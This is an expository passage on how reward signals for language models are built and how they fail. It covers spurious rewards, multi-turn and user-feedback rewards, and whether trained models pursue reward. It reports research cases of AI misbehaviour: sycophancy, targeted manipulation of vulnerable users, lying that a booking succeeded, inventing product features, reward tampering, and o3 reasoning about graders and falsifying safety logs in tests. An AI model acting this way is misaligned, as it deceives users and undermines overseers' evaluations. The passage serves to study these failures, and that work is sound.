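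The information about quality comes from whoever wrote the reference. Here, GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, picked the keywords and wrote the style checks. A policy trained this way learns to cover what GPT-4o-mini would cover, which is useful for a small model but much less useful for one that already writes better than its references.

### Agreement and confidence

When trainers have neither a rubric nor a reference, as with a mathematics problem that has no known solution, they can sample many answers from the model, treat the most common one as correct and reward the responses that reach it. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and its wrong answers vary, the most common answer is almost always right, and training pushes the success rate towards 100%. If the model is right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the most common answer is usually that mistake,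 and training makes it more frequent.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to see where such votes go wrong. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of medium frequency could be either and supplied much of the misleading reward.

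The vote adds no information from outside the model. It makes the model give its most common answer more reliably, which helps when correct answers match and errors are scattered. Condolence notes don't match in that way, and among the three in the example, the vote would favour the commonplace A, as the endogenous reward did.

A model's confidence is a closely related signal. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

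$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The reference model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats, while a policy that always writes A, or always writes C, has an entropy of 0. Training for low entropy therefore rewards certainty regardless of which text the model is certain about, and the result depends on the model's starting probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work in which lowering entropy token by token substantially improved reasoning without any feedback on the answers. It compares this to training on random rewards, which also mainly changes how spread out the probabilities are.

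A policy can also act as its own rubric grader, which removes the need for a second model. Unlike a fixed outside grader, it changes during training, so it can raise its reward by approving more as well as by writing better. Dash and colleagues found that within 400 training steps the model answered "yes" to nearly every criterion, so its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Their remedy is to train the model's grading on labelled examples, which supply some outside information, and to penalise blanket approval.

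### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why we can't judge these signals only by whether the trained model improves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on several rewards and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
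| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewarding right answers did, even though it contains no information about quality. Its expected advantage is zero for every response, so the ordinary policy gradient should average to zero. If Shao and colleagues had tried only the first two rewards, the vote would have looked like a nearly perfect substitute for the right answers.

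Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the limit on each update that the DAPO team loosened because it favoured common tokens over rare ones. Under that limit, even random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo 2, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

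*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random rewards did little and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

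Another explanation in the review is that strong models gain from many kinds of training. Researchers who favor it calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The test on new problems seems to be the strongest single piece of evidence, because most of the gain disappears when models can't rely on memory.

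The score before training can also mislead, because a low score may only mean that the model's answers weren't in the form the test required. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

Jiang and colleagues included a random reward in their comparison. On the open-ended tests, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average by 1.4 points, while RLVRR raised it by 21.5, so the content of the signal clearly mattered. On a mathematics test in the same experiment, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.6% with RLVRR and to 59.7% with the random reward.

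## Rewards from whole conversations and from users' behaviour

Rubrics, reference texts and most reward models score a response as soon as the model has written it. But a user may learn only later whether the response helped her, after she has answered a question, asked for changes or acted on the advice. To include these later effects in the reward, a trainer has to treat the whole conversation as the episode.

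When the episode is a whole conversation, the user's replies are part of the state, so the trainer can value a question such as "Did you know her father?" only by averaging over the answers users might give. The end of the episode also becomes arbitrary. A user may stop writing because she has what she needs or because she has given up, and the log can look the same in both cases.

The model can also raise its reward by changing what the user believes and wants, since the user often gives the score. In Go, by contrast, no move can change the rule that decides the winner.

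### Hand-written rewards for dialogue

Chatbots of the mid-2010s learned to predict the next line of dialogue, and they tended to say "I don't know" whatever the user had said. That reply is common in the training data and fits almost any remark, but it closes the conversation down. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to reward turns that keep a conversation going. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for up to five turns, counted each turn as one action and added up the rewards of all the turns. The reward for a turn had three parts:

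- *Ease of answering* was high if a standard dialogue model was unlikely to respond with any of eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea".
- *Information flow* was minus the logarithm of the cosine similarity between the speaker's last two turns. A similarity of 0.9 earns 0.11, and a similarity of 0.3 earns 1.20.
- *Coherence* was high if the turn was probable given the conversation so far, and the previous turn was probable given this one.

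Coherence had a weight of 0.5 and the other parts 0.25 each. Human judges then compared the trained model with one that relied on the coherence score alone.

| What the judges compared | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, general quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations, general quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

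The training greatly improved whole conversations but made almost no difference to the general quality of single replies. The judges read conversations between two copies of a model, with no human participants. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding early breakdowns. The trained model averaged 4.5 turns before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 3.4 for the competing model.

The trained model still got into loops that the reward didn't penalise. The information-flow reward compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, so two copies of the model could ask each other's name and age endlessly without either repeating its previous turn. Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written formula can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and say that real rewards from people would be better.

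### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score the conversation as a whole and credit each reply with the score it leads to on average. Let $t_{1:j}$ be the conversation up to and including the model's reply $m_j$, let $f$ be a possible continuation, and let $g$ be the user's goal. The *multiturn-aware reward* of the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}, f \mid g)\big]$$

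This is the action value of a whole reply, which the trainer estimates from rollouts. Each rollout needs a user as well as a model, so GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has a goal but doesn't state it fully. The simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns to save computation.

The conversation-level score $R^*$ adds up three things:

$$R^* \approx S(\text{final result},\, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

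The first term compares the final result with a reference solution $y_g$, the second penalizes length, and the third is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The whole conversation is scored once, so adding turns doesn't in itself raise the score.

A clarifying question can score badly now but well later. Suppose a user wants a condolence note for a friend whose father has died. A general note like A is worth 0.6 to her, and a note with a true memory of the father is worth 1. The model can write the general note at once, or first ask whether she has a memory to share. Each extra exchange subtracts 0.1 from the value.

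A grader that sees only the current reply gives the general note 0.6 and the question 0, since the question contains no note. If three quarters of users answer the question with a memory and the rest get the general note, the question is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a quarter of the users who get the general note at once come back and ask for a memory to be added, writing that note at once is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675, so the question is the better reply when the whole conversation is scored. The question also avoids the problem with note C, because the memory comes from someone who knew the father.

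The ranking depends on the penalty per exchange and on the simulated user. With a penalty of 0.3, asking the question is worth 0.6 and writing the note immediately is worth 0.625. With the original penalty, if only one user in ten has a memory to share and nobody asks for a rewrite, asking is worth 0.54 and writing immediately is worth 0.6. Training with a simulated user who always has an anecdote would therefore make the model ask too often.

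Wu and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not wanted. The other was a question about her requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the program higher, and both replies scored zero on task success measured at once. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question.

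The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward and tested it with simulated users on three tasks.

| Model | Articles, overlap with the original (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| CollabLLM, trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |

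The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements. The rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics counts as a 32% gain but is eight more problems out of 200. A judge's score for interactivity rose much more, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included a similar score.

The researchers also tested CollabLLM with real people, recruiting 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. With CollabLLM, 57% of writers rated their document between 9 and 10, compared with 39% with the original model. The third assistant, which simply had instructions to ask questions, was the slowest, and one writer complained that it kept asking the same questions.

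CollabLLM may also produce too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it responded to 53% of the ambiguous ones with a request for clarification, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

The first term of the score requires a reference solution, which all three training tasks have. An open conversation has no reference solution, so its score would consist only of a length penalty and a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was.

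### Users' behaviour as the reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the language models behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Meta measured *breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user engages with the product, and *depth*, the total engagement of those who engage at all. It tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

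A weekly test gives one result for a whole model, far too little to train on. The main reward therefore came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to annotators' rankings of how engaging each response was. The team also built *user-signal models*, which predict what a user will do next: carry on chatting within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji, or write feedback. For a conversation $x$, a response $y$ and a signal $s$ that is 1 if the user does the thing in question and 0 if not, the loss is

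$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

In a small study, predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting agreed closely with the preference model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged the user-signal models unsuitable for direct optimisation because they found four biases that a policy could exploit.

Users tend to give feedback late in a conversation. They often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer at the end, so the predictor scores wordy answers above questions. Multiturn-aware rewards are meant to correct this bias. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as the conversation closes, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to give flattery high scores.

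The predictors also learn patterns that have little to do with the quality of the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a network can predict the reaction by recognising the activity. It can also use how satisfied the user sounded in earlier turns. These differences cancel when raters compare two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates a single response, so the network has to fit them.

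A group baseline removes any part of the score that depends only on the earlier conversation. But a reply can still raise its score by making the conversation look like a more popular activity, for instance by turning romantic.

Version 12 failed even though its main reward was a preference model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting the reward model, and they don't say that they trained this version directly on user signals. It looks like the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but with real users in place of a gold reward model.

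Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only to help rank sampled responses for the fine-tuning data. These safeguards protect engagement, but the tests didn't measure whether more engagement was good for users.

### Feedback in users' own words

Most users never press a feedback button, but many react in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations from the public collections LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of these turns contained feedback on the previous response, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing.

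Praise was a doubtful signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users in LMSYS praised the model for complying with an attempt to break its safety rules. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged had none.

The researchers tried training on this feedback in two ways. They first pushed models towards responses that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Vicuna 7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, stayed almost unchanged at 6.1. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3 or 21.3, depending on the source of the conversations. Mistral 7B, which started with much lower scores, improved in most cases.

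Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised responses in light of the users' complaints. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench when trained on the rewrites and 6.38 when trained on fresh answers that ignored the complaints. On WildBench, training on the rewrites gave the lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0. They suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

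### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

In April 2025, user feedback contributed to *sycophancy* in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After an update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable responses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the case doesn't isolate the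 effect of the ratings.

Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If both signals have a weight of 0.5, the frank reply scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.65. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.7 and the primary signal 0.3, the frank reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75.

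The checks before release did not stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The live tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward and were likely to share its faults.

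OpenAI said in a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help when users come to regret a pleasant conversation, but less when the model has persuaded them to be satisfied.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied where such training can lead. They started from Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and let language models play the users and rate the conversations. After each round they trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new ones. They used KTO, a method that learns from single ratings where DPO needs pairs. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four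 of their settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk her out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful got advice that left out the risks.
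- In political discussions, the model learned to agree with the user, however extreme her views.

The false booking resembles note C because in both cases the person giving the score can't check the claim. In the therapy chats, by contrast, the user can see everything the model writes, and the problem is that she likes it.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran tests in which only some users were vulnerable. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the others.

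Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. A model that treats all users alike averages 0.96 with sound advice and −0.96 with encouragement, so it learns to give sound advice. A model that can tell users apart averages 1 by encouraging the vulnerable users and giving everyone else sound advice. A reward model that pools raters can't identify them, but a model in conversation often has clues about who the user is.

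Such behaviour is hard to find. A tester who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user, and will otherwise see only a few. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety data into training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harm only a little. Using a language-model judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

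All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote signs of gullibility or independence into the users' backgrounds. Real users may give fainter clues. Williams and colleagues also call their risky-advice setting unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The targeting result makes this objection less serious, since targeting requires only a few real users who behave like the simulated ones.

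### Judging after the consequences

A user who thanks the model for booking a flight would lower her rating if she learned at the airport that the booking didn't exist. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the rater has seen what followed. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the paper uses a language model to simulate them.

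Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards, which determines what she will do. Let $s$ be the facts that determine how her choice turns out, and $U$ the benefit she gets. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s)}[U(s,z)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes about the facts and $P$ is what the simulator predicts without reading the conversation. The model's words can change $b$, so under foresight it can gain by misleading her.

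Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one on offer lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot says the television has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, she buys it and expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a benefit of 0. A reward based on foresight is therefore higher for the lie, while a reward based on hindsight is −1 for the lie and 0 for the honest answer.

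Liang and colleagues trained Llama models as shopping assistants, using Llama 3.1 70B to play the user, simulate the outcome and give the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the user fell below zero. The model had learned to invent good features and play down bad ones. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

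They then tested two of the shopping models on 200 people, each with a requirement to meet. The participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
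| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the conversation, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart, so a company that collected only thumbs-ups at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The shoppers weren't spending their own money, and they chose from prepared questions and received prepared answers, but the gap between the assistants after the outcome was large.

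One objection is that the simulator becomes the new proxy. Liang and colleagues reply that its errors don't depend on what the model tells the user, so the model has no incentive to distort them. This removes the reward for deceiving the user about the facts, but the model can still exploit errors the simulator already makes. If the simulator overrates one brand's reliability, the model can get more reward by steering every shopper to that brand. The rater also remembers the conversation when she gives her rating, so the model's charm may still affect it. MONA would keep the later outcome out of the reward altogether.

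This matters more when the outcome is harder to predict. In the shop, the simulator only has to check whether a product has a listed feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time, as they would after advice on whether to take a job. For note C, a simulator would have to guess whether the father really spoke of his child with pride and how the child would feel on reading the note, and the model's reward would depend on those guesses.

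## What the resulting system maximises

The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings learned to make up good features for its products. It may have been pursuing high ratings, or it may have learned to describe products favourably without representing ratings at all. Both explanations fit its behaviour in the shop, but they imply different behaviour if the assistant could enter the ratings itself.

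What the system maximises depends partly on whether and how its developer uses reward. The developer can leave reward out, consult it every time the system writes something, or use it only during training.

### A predictor, a search and a trained policy

Suppose the reward model scores the condolence notes 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, as before. The reference model is a pure predictor and writes C 10% of the time. A best-of-10 search samples ten notes from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A trained policy has reached the optimum for a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$. The trainer then notices that the memory in C is invented and lowers C's score to −1.

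| System | Writes C before the change | Writes C after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 10% | 10% |
| Best-of-10 search | 65% | Almost never |
| Trained policy | 66% | 66%, until someone trains it again |

Before the scores changed, counting notes could not distinguish the search from the trained policy. The search uses the scores each time it writes, so it follows the new ones at once. The policy's weights reflect only the old scores, so it would change its behaviour without more training only if it had learned to work out what the scorer rewards and then received information about the change. Researchers began measuring whether trained language models do this in 2026.

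### The predictor and the characters it writes

Next-token training lowers the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over existing text, which preserves the spread of human choices that pure reward maximisation removes. If 60% of human writers would choose A, 30% B and 10% C, the best predictor gives them exactly those probabilities. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss as soon as a writer chose B.

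Prediction training also doesn't reward the model for influencing what comes next. The text is fixed, and the model's output never becomes part of its next input, so the model can't improve its predictions by steering a conversation towards easier topics.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) separates the simulator, which is the network, from the characters it simulates, and argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals. Their competence can also vary, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a predictor trained on human text can continue a story about a smuggler, and may plan competently towards the smuggler's goals. But the same network would equally well predict the customs officer who catches him, or end the scene.

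One objection is that predicting an agent well requires doing some of the agent's reasoning. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, a model has to find strong moves. A commenter on a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that a model trained only to predict is still somewhat goal-directed because it has to simulate goal-directed agents, though it is less so than a model trained by reinforcing its own samples.

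This objection is sound, but it does not show that the network has a goal in the world, since the network uses the chess reasoning to make its prediction. A more worrying version concerns how the network chooses what to compute and what to remember, given its limited computation. Choosing by expected consequences might work better than fixed habits, so training might favour it, and a network that reasons this way about its own computation might come to reason the same way about the world. It might even predict well only because doing so served some other aim. Several steps in this argument are speculative.

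The network's text can cause harm even though the network has no goal. If someone connects a simulated smuggler to a bank account, his plans can have real effects.

### A search follows its evaluator

Best-of-*n* sampling and tree search add a score that determines which text is kept, which a predictor alone lacks. In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, written soon after the release of GPT-3, Leo Gao (2020) showed how little a developer would need to add.

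Gao's example goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The program describes the current situation to the language model and prompts it to list possible actions. It then describes a sequence of actions, such as searching eBay for the cheapest paperclips and spending $100 on the first result, and prompts the model to predict how many paperclips the buyer will have. The list of actions serves as a policy, and the predicted number of paperclips serves as a value estimate. Tree search uses both to find the most promising action. The language model then breaks that action into smaller steps, translates them into commands and summarises what happened, and the program repeats the process.

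The language model in this design only predicts text, but the whole program chooses actions to maximise the number of paperclips. If its owner replaced "paperclips" with "staples" in the question, the program would maximise staples instead from the next step on.

More exactly, the program maximises the model's estimate of the number of paperclips. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets an absurdly high estimate, perhaps because its description resembles a tall story. A search over 10 plans will include such a plan about 1% of the time, and a search over 5,000 will include one more than 99% of the time. Gao called the proposal a thought experiment because GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting what actions lead to. He said the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would be much better at this.

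Researchers have disagreed about whether even AlphaZero optimises reward, since its search relies on a network's estimates of unfinished games. Some argue that the program only follows those estimates, which past rewards shaped. Others argue that the network only saves time, because a longer search corrects its mistakes and an exhaustive one would reach the end of every game and use the true results. Go programs with tree search give up territory when they are ahead, because their reward counts wins and ignores the margin, so they evidently follow the result more closely than things that usually go with winning, such as territory.

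The second view seems right for Go in the limit of exhaustive search. But even an exhaustive search over condolence notes would still depend on the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Reward was used to select the trained policy in the table, but the policy doesn't use the reward when it writes. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people who overlook this difference misunderstand reinforcement learning. In the policy gradient, reward is a multiplier that determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that produced an action. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, so on Turner's account reward shapes a policy's goals but isn't necessarily one of them.

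Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. In his example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Many cases that people call reward hacking don't meet this definition. A model that hard-codes the expected outputs of a test has found an unintended way to get reward, but it may have learned only a habit of making tests pass. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO.

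*What goals will AIs have?*, an essay about a hypothetical future agent, gives the main opposing argument. If a capable agent pursues anything other than reinforcement, it will lose reward by doing so in some training episodes. Training will then adjust it towards whatever would have scored higher. An agent that understands its situation will get the most reinforcement by trying to get it.

The essay also lists replies to this argument. Such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite training run. Most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement, although a similar process shaped them. Developers could set traps that offer reward for plainly forbidden behaviour and see whether the agent takes the reward. The agent might also settle on a simpler goal that matched reward throughout training. In one experiment, a small network learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always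 near the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network often ignored it and went to the corner.

One reason for scepticism is weaker for language models. A network that starts with random weights has no concept of reward at first, so training can't reinforce the pursuit of it, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and badly behaved AI before reinforcement learning begins. The restriction to model-free methods may also exclude less than it seems to, since a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns to plan internally.

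According to a separate argument from early 2026, systems that choose actions through reinforcement learning combined with search and planning will tend to be ruthless. Someone has to write the reward function as a program, nobody knows how to write one whose maximum would be good for people, and a strong planner finds solutions its designers didn't consider. In one old experiment, an evolutionary algorithm produced a player for five-in-a-row on an infinite board that won by placing moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. A learned reward model doesn't help, on this argument, because the inputs that maximise such a model are usually bizarre.

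The argument mostly doesn't apply to today's language models, because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. That could change as developers add more reinforcement learning. The argument doesn't require a system to maximise reward perfectly, since a planner with a muddled mixture of goals would still be dangerous if concern for people wasn't among them. For planners, the weakest step is the claim that every obvious reward would fail. Its proponents support this mainly by rejecting particular proposals, and they think a solution probably exists.

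### What each account predicts about the scorer

These accounts are hard to tell apart while the scorer works as intended. They imply different behaviour when the system can influence the scorer, for instance by editing the program that computes its reward.

| What the trained system pursues | What it does when it can edit the scorer |
|---|---|
| Goals and habits that reward reinforced, as Turner expects | Leaves the scorer alone, unless training reinforced edits of that kind |
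| Getting reinforced | Makes the scorer give full marks for anything |
| Doing what the training scorer would reward | Keeps working for the original scorer, since an edited one no longer measures what it pursues |
| Something that happened to accompany reward, like the corner of the maze | Edits the scorer only if that serves the substitute |
| Reward, through search and planning | Plans around the scorer and the people who maintain it |

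If part of a planning agent's reward function has never been triggered, that part has not shaped the agent's goals. An agent that understood this might delete that part to keep its current goals from changing.

Direct evidence of tampering is scarce. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model edited it in well under 1% of trials, as Turner's account predicts. But a model that wanted to satisfy the original scorer would also have left the code alone, so the experiment is mainly evidence against a strong drive to get reinforced.

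### Models that reason about their graders

A model that pursues the grader's approval has to think about the grader, and reasoning models often write out their thoughts. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for such thoughts in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task. They studied checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a period of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

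Metagaming increased over this stretch in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Metagaming rose even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be evaluating it.

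Metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better or worse. In one test, the model answers a survey about its plans for power and then gives a safety board a copy of its answers, which the model can falsify. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The later training that produced the released o3 had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the fall in the first test means that the model acts well for better reasons or has the same reasons as before but no longer writes them down. Metagaming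 is rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agent.

Written reasoning is ambiguous evidence, because "This should get a high reward" may state a goal or loosely mean that the answer is good. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* reviews the published transcripts and questions whether they show what the study claims. A smaller test, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, also gave the released o3 lower scores than the two earlier checkpoints. A reader suggested that the safety training in between caused the difference.

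### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader also changes its actions. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

The researchers couldn't state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because models recognise this as a test. In one such trial, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that presented those wishes as fact. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on that information.

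A belief about the grader alone would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them because it infers that users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain feature and that another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy shows the feature at a rate $p$ and the second at a rate $q$, the measure is the difference between their log-odds:

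$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%, the measure is 1.39 + 0.41, or about 1.8.

As a check, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. On three other evaluations, it failed to show that the version trained to please users preferred them to the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. This is plausible because the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

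They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the same capabilities training, with 36 retrained copies of each. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

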